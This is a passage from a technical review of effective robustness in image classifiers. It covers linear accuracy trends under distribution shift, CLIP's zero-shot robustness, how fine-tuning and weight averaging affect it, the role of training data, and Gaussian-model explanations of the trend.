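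Most interventions gave models little or no effective robustness on these natural shifts. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on extra data, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small.

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
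| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from Google's JFT-300M | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

The ResNet-152 result is the clearest because that model nearly matches an ordinary ResNet-50 in the testbed on ImageNet accuracy (76.2% and 76.1%) but is nearly 3 points better on ImageNetV2. The last two rows show that a huge dataset isn't sufficient. The models differ in architecture and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

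Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, with as few as 1/32 of the images or 1/8 of the classes, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. This fits the later finding that data from the same source moves a model along the line. It suggests that the effect of extra data on effective robustness depends on how the data differs from ImageNet. The experiment can't rule out a benefit that appears only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

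The results are better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of distorting training images, was 11.2 points above the line. An adversarially trained network with components that remove noise from its internal features was 22.7 points above it and had a relative robustness of +5.7, so it passed both tests. Some models trained on extra data were even further above the line, by up to 29.1 points, but their training images may have included renditions, which would make the shift smaller for them than for models trained on ImageNet.

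Performance on synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix raised its average accuracy on artificially corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1. Across the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

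### Adversarial training and video frames

The two measures differed most clearly for adversarially trained models. Neighboring frames of a video look almost identical to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. To test for this, Taori and colleagues measured ID accuracy on one frame from each video. For OOD accuracy, they counted a model as right only if it was also right on all the similar-looking frames nearby, up to 20.

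On average, adversarially trained models were 6.7 points above the line on the video collection ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust. For relative robustness, the fair comparison is among variants of a single network, ResNet-50. The adversarially trained variants averaged +4.3 and +3.9 points of effective robustness on the two collections, but −8.5 and −0.7 points of relative robustness. Adversarial training made the models' answers more consistent from frame to frame, but it lowered single-frame accuracy so much that the ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the harder test.

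This loss of accuracy remains large. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of adversarially robust models with ordinary ones, found that even the most robust were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on unmodified images than the median ordinary model. Because these differences are between separate models on standard images, they don't directly measure relative robustness. But they do mean that an adversarially trained model still needs a large benefit under a shift to make up for its lower standard accuracy.

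### Which test set counts as in-distribution

Effective robustness assumes that the standard test set comes from the same source as the training data. This is roughly true for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP and similar models, which learn from captioned pictures collected online. These models can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet, by matching each picture to a phrase containing a class name. They are often far above the line on the usual plot.

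In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this advantage can depend on the ID test set. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. They also built a test set from YFCC by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

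The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, and mostly below them when it showed YFCC accuracy. This happens because a model tends to do worse on a test set that comes from a different source than its training data. Its low score on that test set leads to a low prediction for the shifted data, and its actual accuracy there is higher than predicted.

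Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, and expit is the inverse of the logit. On logit axes this is a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above the plane. To get models with many combinations of x and y, they trained on subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They ran the same comparison with LAION-15M, another collection of captioned images.

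The table gives each group's effective robustness, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings) and ObjectNet.

| Comparison | Training data | Models | ImageNet as the only ID test set (points) | Both ID test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| | YFCC | 13 | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| | Mixtures | 54 | +0.73 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
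| | LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| | Mixtures | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

These baselines come from all the models in each comparison, not just the standard ones, so the scores must average near zero and only the differences between groups are informative. The LAION models' lead over the ImageNet models was 11 points with one ID test set and disappeared with two.

Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the same models, but the improvement here was far too large to be explained by that alone. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Shi, Carlini and colleagues also tested the plane on models they had not used to fit it. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6. On ImageNet-R, these models were still 7.5 points above the plane, compared with 39.8 points above the line.

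They conclude that CLIP models used in this way generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. Someone who needs to classify sketches may still do better with a LAION model than with an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy, but the plane shows that this advantage is largely predictable from the model's accuracy on data like its own training data. This is evidence that the training method adds no special robustness, but it doesn't count against the value of the broader data. Similarly, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that for language models, pretraining data determines the trend between losses on different datasets, while architecture has little effect.

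The plane is also harder to use than the line. It requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which developers of large models often keep private, and fitting it takes many extra training runs. It assumes that the two ID test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues do not propose replacing the original measure for models trained on a single dataset.

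### Using the severity of mistakes instead

Another way to compare models with different training data is to replace ID accuracy with the severity of a model's mistakes on the same ImageNet pictures, as Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) did in *LCA-on-the-Line*. Calling a cat a dog is a milder mistake than calling it a car, because cats and dogs are closer in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy.

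For a true class y and a predicted class y′, they find the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific category that contains both. The distance is

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(LCA(y, y′))

where f is a node's information content, which is higher for more specific categories. A model's LCA distance is the average over the pictures it gets wrong, so a low value means mild mistakes.

LCA-on-the-Line tested 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with text. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 31.6% on ObjectNet. A CLIP model built on the same type of network had lower accuracy on ImageNet, at 57.9%, but higher accuracy on ObjectNet, at 39.8%. ImageNet accuracy therefore ranks the two models incorrectly for ObjectNet. LCA distance, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 6.54 for the ordinary network and 6.33 for CLIP.

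| Shifted test set | R² with ImageNet accuracy | R² with LCA distance on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them) | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

On the last four test sets, ImageNet accuracy predicts performance poorly because the two families of models form separate lines. Within one family, it remains a good predictor on most of the shifts. Much of the benefit of LCA distance therefore comes from putting both families on one line, and it may be less useful for comparing models within a family. On ImageNetV2, which looks much like ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is a far better predictor than LCA distance. Shi, Gare and colleagues also expect LCA distance to work less well on datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR-10.

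Their explanation is that mild mistakes are a sign that a model uses features that carry over to new data. A model that recognizes ostriches by their long legs and neck will confuse them with flamingos, while one that relies on the grass behind them may label them lions. To test this, they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 with labels that gave partial credit for nearby classes, then averaged its weights with those of an ordinary last layer. This raised accuracy by about one point on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet compared with averaging two ordinary layers, with almost no change on ImageNet. The gain fits the explanation but is much too small to account for the difference between the families.

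The exact hierarchy seems to matter less than having one. Shi, Gare and colleagues built 75 alternatives to WordNet by clustering image features from each of their models. With these, the correlation between LCA distance and ObjectNet accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.96 for WordNet.

### Recent use and a competing definition

Researchers still use fitted lines to separate robustness from accuracy. *CNS-Bench* fits a line to 16 models trained on ImageNet, then compares image-network architectures by the accuracy they gain beyond what the line predicts. The line differs between shifts, so each shift needs its own baseline.

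However, "effective robustness" no longer always means height above a trend line. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) uses the term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from the earlier definition. The ratio needs no baseline models, but it varies among models on the same trend line. On the ImageNetV2 line, it is 0.84 for a model with 76% ID accuracy and 0.88 for one with 85%, though neither is above the line. Replacing a model's answers with random guesses also raises the ratio. In the CIFAR-10.2 example, it rises from 0.84 to 0.86 when half the answers are random, and to 1 when all of them are.

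Ponnock's experiments show that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Small image networks were trained to copy a pretrained network's attention across a picture. Training ended when ID accuracy stopped improving, which happened after 145, 220 and 290 passes through the data in three otherwise identical runs. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the ratio was 0.437 for the shortest run and 0.478 for the longest. Across 15 runs of this kind, the correlation between training length and the ratio was 0.978. When Ponnock recomputed effective robustness as height above a fitted baseline, its relation with training length became negative.

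ID accuracy also rose with longer training, so the two definitions could give different results. Ponnock's main comparisons avoid this problem by using saved versions of the models with nearly equal ID accuracy. For such models, the ratio, the height above the line and plain OOD accuracy all give the same ranking.

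## Experiments with pretraining, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Taori and colleagues found some accurate ImageNet models above the line. Most of these had been trained on extra data, but they also differed in architecture and training method. Later experiments varied the training data more deliberately and checked whether the models still fell on the line.

A developer can use a pretrained model in several ways. Zero-shot use applies it to a task without training on that task's data. Fine-tuning trains it further on the task's data, usually adjusting all its parameters. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network fixed and fits only a new last layer. In each case, ID accuracy means accuracy on data like the task's training set, even though the model was pretrained on other data.

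### ImageNet models on other tasks

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared them with models trained from scratch. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10, the FMoW satellite images and the iWildCam animal photos. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as the others, so their OOD gains were no larger than their ID gains predicted. On iWildCam they followed a different line, whose position seemed to depend on weight decay, a training setting that penalizes large parameters.

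Miller and colleagues conjecture that camera viewpoints explain the difference. Each iWildCam camera stays in one place, so the training photos show animals from a limited set of angles, while ImageNet shows objects from many. Pretraining on ImageNet may therefore help a network handle a new camera's viewpoint. It would help little on FMoW, because satellite images are always taken from above. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that lighting, pose or background might matter instead.

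They also tested ImageNet networks zero-shot on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so the networks could classify enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures if their answers were limited to the relevant classes. The networks had not trained on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training should have favored its original test set over the replication. Their results formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal than the line for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

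The smaller drop for zero-shot models suggests that part of the usual drop comes from bias toward the training set. A model trained on CIFAR-10 picks up patterns that help more on the old test images than on the new ones. But the zero-shot line is still below the diagonal, so bias can't be the whole explanation. The new images also seem to be harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets. Linear probes and other methods between zero-shot use and full training were generally closer to the ordinary line.

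### One model during fine-tuning

If zero-shot models are off the line and fine-tuned ones are often on it, a model must return to the line at some point during fine-tuning. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested models after every pass through the data to see when this happens.

One model was a large ResNet-152 pretrained on Google's JFT collection. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 peaked partway through, then fell to zero. Smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Networks trained from random parameters had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

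As the model loses effective robustness, its ID and OOD accuracy both keep rising, but OOD accuracy rises more slowly than the line predicts. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy, and 91.8% at 97%. Suppose a model has 84% OOD accuracy when its ID accuracy reaches 90%, and finishes with 92% OOD accuracy and 97% ID accuracy. Its OOD accuracy has risen by 8 points, while its effective robustness has fallen from 4.5 points to 0.2. Stopping training when effective robustness peaks would give up accuracy on both test sets.

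The same ResNet-152 kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R after losing all of it on ImageNetV2.

The peak was higher for larger models and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets. This is compatible with the earlier finding that changing how much of ImageNet a model trains on does not change its effective robustness, because the additional data here came from a different source than the task's data.

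Forgetting the pretraining data doesn't seem to explain why the model loses its robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Reusing the ImageNet class labels and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

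Models at their peak also get different pictures right than standard models do. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, no standard model in the testbed gave the right class. The best pretrained model at its peak classified 237 of these correctly, about 10%. These 237 pictures came from 198 different classes, and the team found no pattern when they looked through them.

### CLIP before and after training on ImageNet

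CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made zero-shot use the best-known way to get higher accuracy on shifted data than the line predicts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and tested it on ImageNet and seven natural shifts. All the zero-shot CLIP models were far above the line for ImageNet models, and they shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

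The team then fitted a linear probe to the best CLIP model using ImageNet's training set. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but its average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell on four others, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

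A few labeled examples were enough to bring CLIP closer to the line. A probe fitted to 16 pictures per class, using the same pretrained network as zero-shot CLIP, matched its ImageNet accuracy but did worse on the shifted sets. Differences in general accuracy therefore can't explain the result.

Fine-tuning doesn't always remove the whole advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared models across several network designs and five natural shifts, and found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced their robustness but that a significant amount remained. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts.

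### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep much of the robustness that fine-tuning removes. They fine-tune the model as usual, then average its parameters with those of the zero-shot model:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the set of zero-shot parameters, θ₁ is the set of fine-tuned parameters, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original.

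The table gives their results for a large CLIP model with α = 0.5. The five shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The last column shows how far the model is above the ImageNetV2 probit line given earlier.

| Version of the model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
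| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 73.4 | +5.8 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 75.8 | 72.6 | +0.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 | +0.3 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | +2.2 |

Full fine-tuning brings the model almost back to the ImageNetV2 line and lowers its average accuracy on the five shifts by nearly five points. The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on average across the five shifts. It therefore has positive relative robustness compared with either model, although its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is less than half that of the zero-shot model.

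Averaging the parameters of two neural networks that started from different random parameters typically produces a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. Wortsman and colleagues looked for an explanation in the simpler case where only the last layer changes. The two models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident on the kind of data where it is more accurate. The averaged model's predictions therefore tend to match the zero-shot model's on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model's on ImageNet.

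The method also helped outside the ImageNet family. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised OOD performance by 3.5 points on FMoW, 6.2 on iWildCam and 2.1 on CIFAR-10.2, and lowered ID performance by at most 0.3 points.

The same experiments showed that fine-tuned CLIP models with almost equal ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who selects a model by its ID accuracy. Changing the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.00003 changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, changing such settings only moved a model along the line. In some cases, it is better not to fine-tune the whole model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that on the datasets furthest out of distribution, every method that fine-tuned the full network did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

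### Captions or pictures

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in the amount and source of its training data, its use of captions and its training objective, and any of these could explain its effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found one clue when they matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand and tested a JFT model without fine-tuning. The model had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as zero-shot CLIP, although it had never trained on captions and its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

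Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, then trained the same type of image network on these pictures either with the captions, as CLIP does, or with ordinary class labels. On most shifts both groups of models followed roughly the same line, so learning from captions gave no extra robustness when the pictures were the same. Neither group came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

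They also tried the reverse, removing the language model from a setting where CLIP is robust. They took a network trained on the YFCC-15M pictures without their captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The captions were used only to assign these labels, by matching words. This model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's.

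The wording of the text prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Some of the more than 100 prompt variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Models trained on ImageNet alone with objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size based on the earlier subsampling experiments, and concluded that the training distribution is the main cause.

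A later comparison makes the role of language less certain. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. More varied training data raised the effective robustness of both, but CLIP consistently did better. Data may therefore account for most of CLIP's advantage, but not all of it.

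### Similar pictures in the training data

A training distribution could help in two ways. Varied pictures might lead a model to learn features that work on unfamiliar data, or a web-scale dataset might contain pictures like those in the shifted test sets, which would then not be out of distribution for CLIP. The reanalysis by Shi, Carlini and colleagues, which added a second in-distribution (ID) test set, had already indicated that how far CLIP is above the line depends on which data count as ID.

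Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing training pictures similar to the test pictures. They started with about 200 million captioned web pictures from the LAION collection and added ImageNet's training set. For each sketch in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture, then deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's training set was.

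A CLIP model trained on the reduced set had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. For that accuracy, the ImageNet line predicts about 14% on the sketches, but the model reached 44.8%, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on the original set. Close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 of the roughly 36 points by which the original model exceeded the line. Similar deletions for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A changed accuracy on those sets by less than 0.4 points.

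However, this procedure deletes only pictures that closely resemble a particular test picture, so others in the same style can remain. For example, it would delete a close match to a test sketch of a dog but could keep sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions such as drawings and paintings still made up at least 6.4% of a dataset reduced in this way, or about 11 million pictures.

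They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labeled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of them, and used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on datasets of the same size.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural test sets (%) | Accuracy on rendition test sets (%) |
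|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy and much of its effective robustness on renditions. The true effect may be slightly larger, because the classifier used to filter the data made some mistakes. In a validation sample, 98% of the pictures it called natural were natural, so around a million that weren't may have remained in the training data.

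On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain natural pictures, the model trained only on natural pictures had about as much effective robustness as the other LAION models. CLIP's position above the line on these sets therefore doesn't depend on renditions. The experiment doesn't show whether this robustness comes from the variety of the web photographs or from their broad resemblance to the test photographs. The 2023 deletions are evidence against very close matches as the cause, but broadly similar pictures are much harder to remove, because a category like "pictures that a ResNet-50 gets wrong" has no clear boundary.

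Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixtures of image styles, keeping the total amount of data similar, and measured accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. So training on varied styles can improve accuracy on a style missing from the training data, though the model remains well short of one that has trained on that style. On very rough line drawings, even models trained on the varied mixtures failed.

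Some exposure to a style can be worse than none. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of other classes that were also possible answers in the test to the training data, accuracy on the tested classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. A likely reason is that the model learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen in that style. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers instead raised accuracy to 36.9%.

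The same concern applies to medical models. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined how well large pretrained models for blood-cell images handle images from other scanners. Fine-tuning on images from one scanner generally helped most on that scanner, so a model that has already trained on a scanner's images can look more robust than it is. But fine-tuning also teaches the task, so the effect of familiarity with the scanner is hard to isolate. Effective robustness couldn't separate the two effects here because the pretrained models all had ID accuracy between 98% and 99.7%, too narrow a range to fit a meaningful line. Their heights above the fitted line mostly repeated their ranking on the new scanners.

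## Mathematical explanations of the linear trend

The pretraining experiments show that training data can move a model off the line, but they don't explain why the line exists. The inequalities of learning theory don't explain it either, because they also allow widely scattered points. Several researchers have therefore looked for simplified settings in which a linear trend follows from explicit assumptions. A good explanation should also account for details such as the better fit on probit axes and the trend's failure on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

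### Easy and hard images

The oldest explanation came with the first CIFAR-10 replication, in which Recht and colleagues treated each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images and assumed that the shift changes only the proportions. If accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of accuracy on the easy ones across models, then accuracies on any two mixtures are also linearly related. They offered this as an illustration rather than a true description of the data. It predicts a straight line on raw percentages, while the observed trends are straighter on probit axes.

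The team's 2019 study replaced the two groups with a continuous scale on which every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill. Suppose a model with skill s is right on an image of difficulty t with probability Φ(s − t), and difficulty is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation v. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(1 + v²))

A second test set has its own mean difficulty m′ and standard deviation v′, but the model's skill s stays the same. Eliminating s gives a straight line on probit axes with slope √(1 + v²)/√(1 + v′²) and intercept (m − m′)/√(1 + v′²). If the new images are harder on average, the intercept is negative, as it is for ImageNetV2.

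This explanation assumes much of what it is meant to explain. If a single number determines a model's accuracy on every test set, then models' accuracies on any two test sets must lie on a curve. The normal distributions only make that curve straight. Miller and colleagues add that it is unclear what difficulty corresponds to in real images. For ImageNetV2, it corresponds in part to the rate at which workers picked an image.

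### Two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues make assumptions about the data instead and derive the line from them. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs with label y are scattered around the point yμ, with independent normal noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. The two classes therefore form round clouds centered at μ and −μ. The shift changes the centers and the noise:

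μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the distance between the classes, γ rescales the noise, and βΔ moves the center by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The models are linear classifiers, which multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and output the sign of the total, θᵀx. The derivation has four steps.

1. Find the ID accuracy. The classifier is right when yθᵀx is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so the accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ)). The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio, and it equals the probit of the accuracy.
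2. Find the probit of the OOD accuracy by putting in the shifted values. It is (α/γ) · θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.
3. Subtract α/γ times the ID probit. This leaves (β/(γσ)) · uᵀΔ, where u = θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of the weights.
4. Estimate what is left. The number uᵀΔ is the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the component is typically about 1/√d in size.

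Theorem 1 makes the last step precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

The classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ on probit axes, and their distance from it shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. The theorem requires the weights to be independent of Δ, which holds for any classifier trained only on ID data. The training method, the settings and the amount of data affect the weights but not the slope, so changing them moves a classifier along the line, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The probit scale arises here because the noise is normal.

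Miller and colleagues simulated this setting with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ of about 0.032 and 100,000 dimensions. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. The leftover term is typically about 0.05 probit units, or 1.3 percentage points. With only 1,000 dimensions and the same β and σ, it would be ten times as large, and the line would be hard to see.

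The bound for a single classifier at 95% probability is 0.14 probit units. Extending the guarantee to 1,000 classifiers at once raises the bound only to 0.23, so the theorem can cover a whole testbed. In the simulation, logistic regression and ridge regression followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbors and random forests also followed it, although they are not linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

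The predicted line has an intercept of zero, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy also has 50% OOD accuracy. But the lines fitted to real data have nonzero intercepts, such as −0.309 for ImageNetV2.

Part of this mismatch may come from the number of classes. A classifier that guesses will score 50% on any data with two classes and 10% with ten. Baek and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.768 for the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2. A line with that slope through 10% on both axes would have an intercept of −0.297, close to the −0.287 they found. For ImageNetV2, with 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives −0.167, about half the fitted value.

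### Shifts that should break the line

The proof assumes that the shift direction is random and that the noise is equal in every direction. Miller and colleagues worked out what happens without these assumptions.

Someone who knows the classifier can make the leftover term large in any number of dimensions by choosing a Δ that points against the weights. In one simulation, a vector of length 0.03 pointed against the weights of one classifier. With the settings above, this would lower the OOD accuracy of a classifier with 90% ID accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%. A random vector of length 1 has a much smaller effect, because its component along the weights is typically only 0.003. Real adversarial examples also break the trend. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks score between 0 and 10% under a common attack, while an adversarially trained network with a standard accuracy of 91% can reach about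 65%.

Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift. The weights then depend on Δ, and the classifier may end up above the line. In a simulation of this, adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that shared part of the shift raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. Each amount of extra data produced roughly its own line, although the theorem doesn't guarantee one in this case. This resembles the separate line for pretrained models on iWildCam.

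The same reasoning may explain why CLIP's advantage depends on the task. With a newly fitted last layer, CLIP was above the line on CIFAR-10 but not clearly above it on the FMoW satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that the web images used to train CLIP contain far more everyday objects than objects relevant to satellite images.

The third departure arises when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, and let the shift add independent noise of variance τ² to every coordinate. The two probits are then

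ID: θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

OOD: θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + τ²‖θ‖²)

Their ratio is the same for all classifiers only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the noise has equal variance in every coordinate and is uncorrelated between coordinates. Otherwise, the added noise most harms classifiers that rely on low-variance coordinates. In the team's simulation, most coordinates had a variance of 1/2 and a few had a variance of 1/200. Adding noise of variance 1/8 multiplies the variance of a high-variance coordinate by 1.25 and that of a low-variance coordinate by 26.

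A classifier that uses only quiet coordinates and has 95% ID accuracy would fall to about 63% on shifted data. One that uses only noisy coordinates and has 85% ID accuracy would fall to about 82%, so it would be the more accurate of the two after the shift. In the simulation, the logistic and ridge regression models that did well on shifted data had a stronger penalty on the sum of squared weights, which discourages heavy reliance on a few quiet coordinates.

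### Matching the noise to the images

If the shift multiplies the covariance matrix by a constant, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor and the linear trend returns. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so CIFAR-10 images vary mostly in smooth patterns and little in fine speckle. Plain Gaussian noise adds equal variance to both.

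The team made two shifted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, one with plain noise and one with noise of similar strength that had the same covariance as the images. They evaluated the same models on both. R² was 0.44 with plain noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise.

This is good evidence for the Gaussian account, because the theory led to a new experiment and predicted its result. But it is a single comparison on one dataset, and matching the covariance gave a looser fit than the best ones, which have an R² above 0.99.

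Covariance also can't easily explain which other shifts produce lines. Artificial fog produces a tight line on CIFAR-10, though there is no obvious reason it should preserve the shape of the covariance. Image corruptions in general produce straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues don't explain why. They present the Gaussian setting as a starting point for theory, not as a description of real images.

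### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume nothing about the shape of the data. They start from the fact that image classifiers share many of their mistakes. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made mistakes independently, they would be both right or both wrong on 62% of images. On ImageNet, the rate for pairs of models is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

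The proof uses a related quantity, the probability that the weaker of two models gets an image right and the stronger one gets it wrong. The similarity condition is that this probability is at most a small number ζ. For independent models with 70% and 80% accuracy, it would be 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

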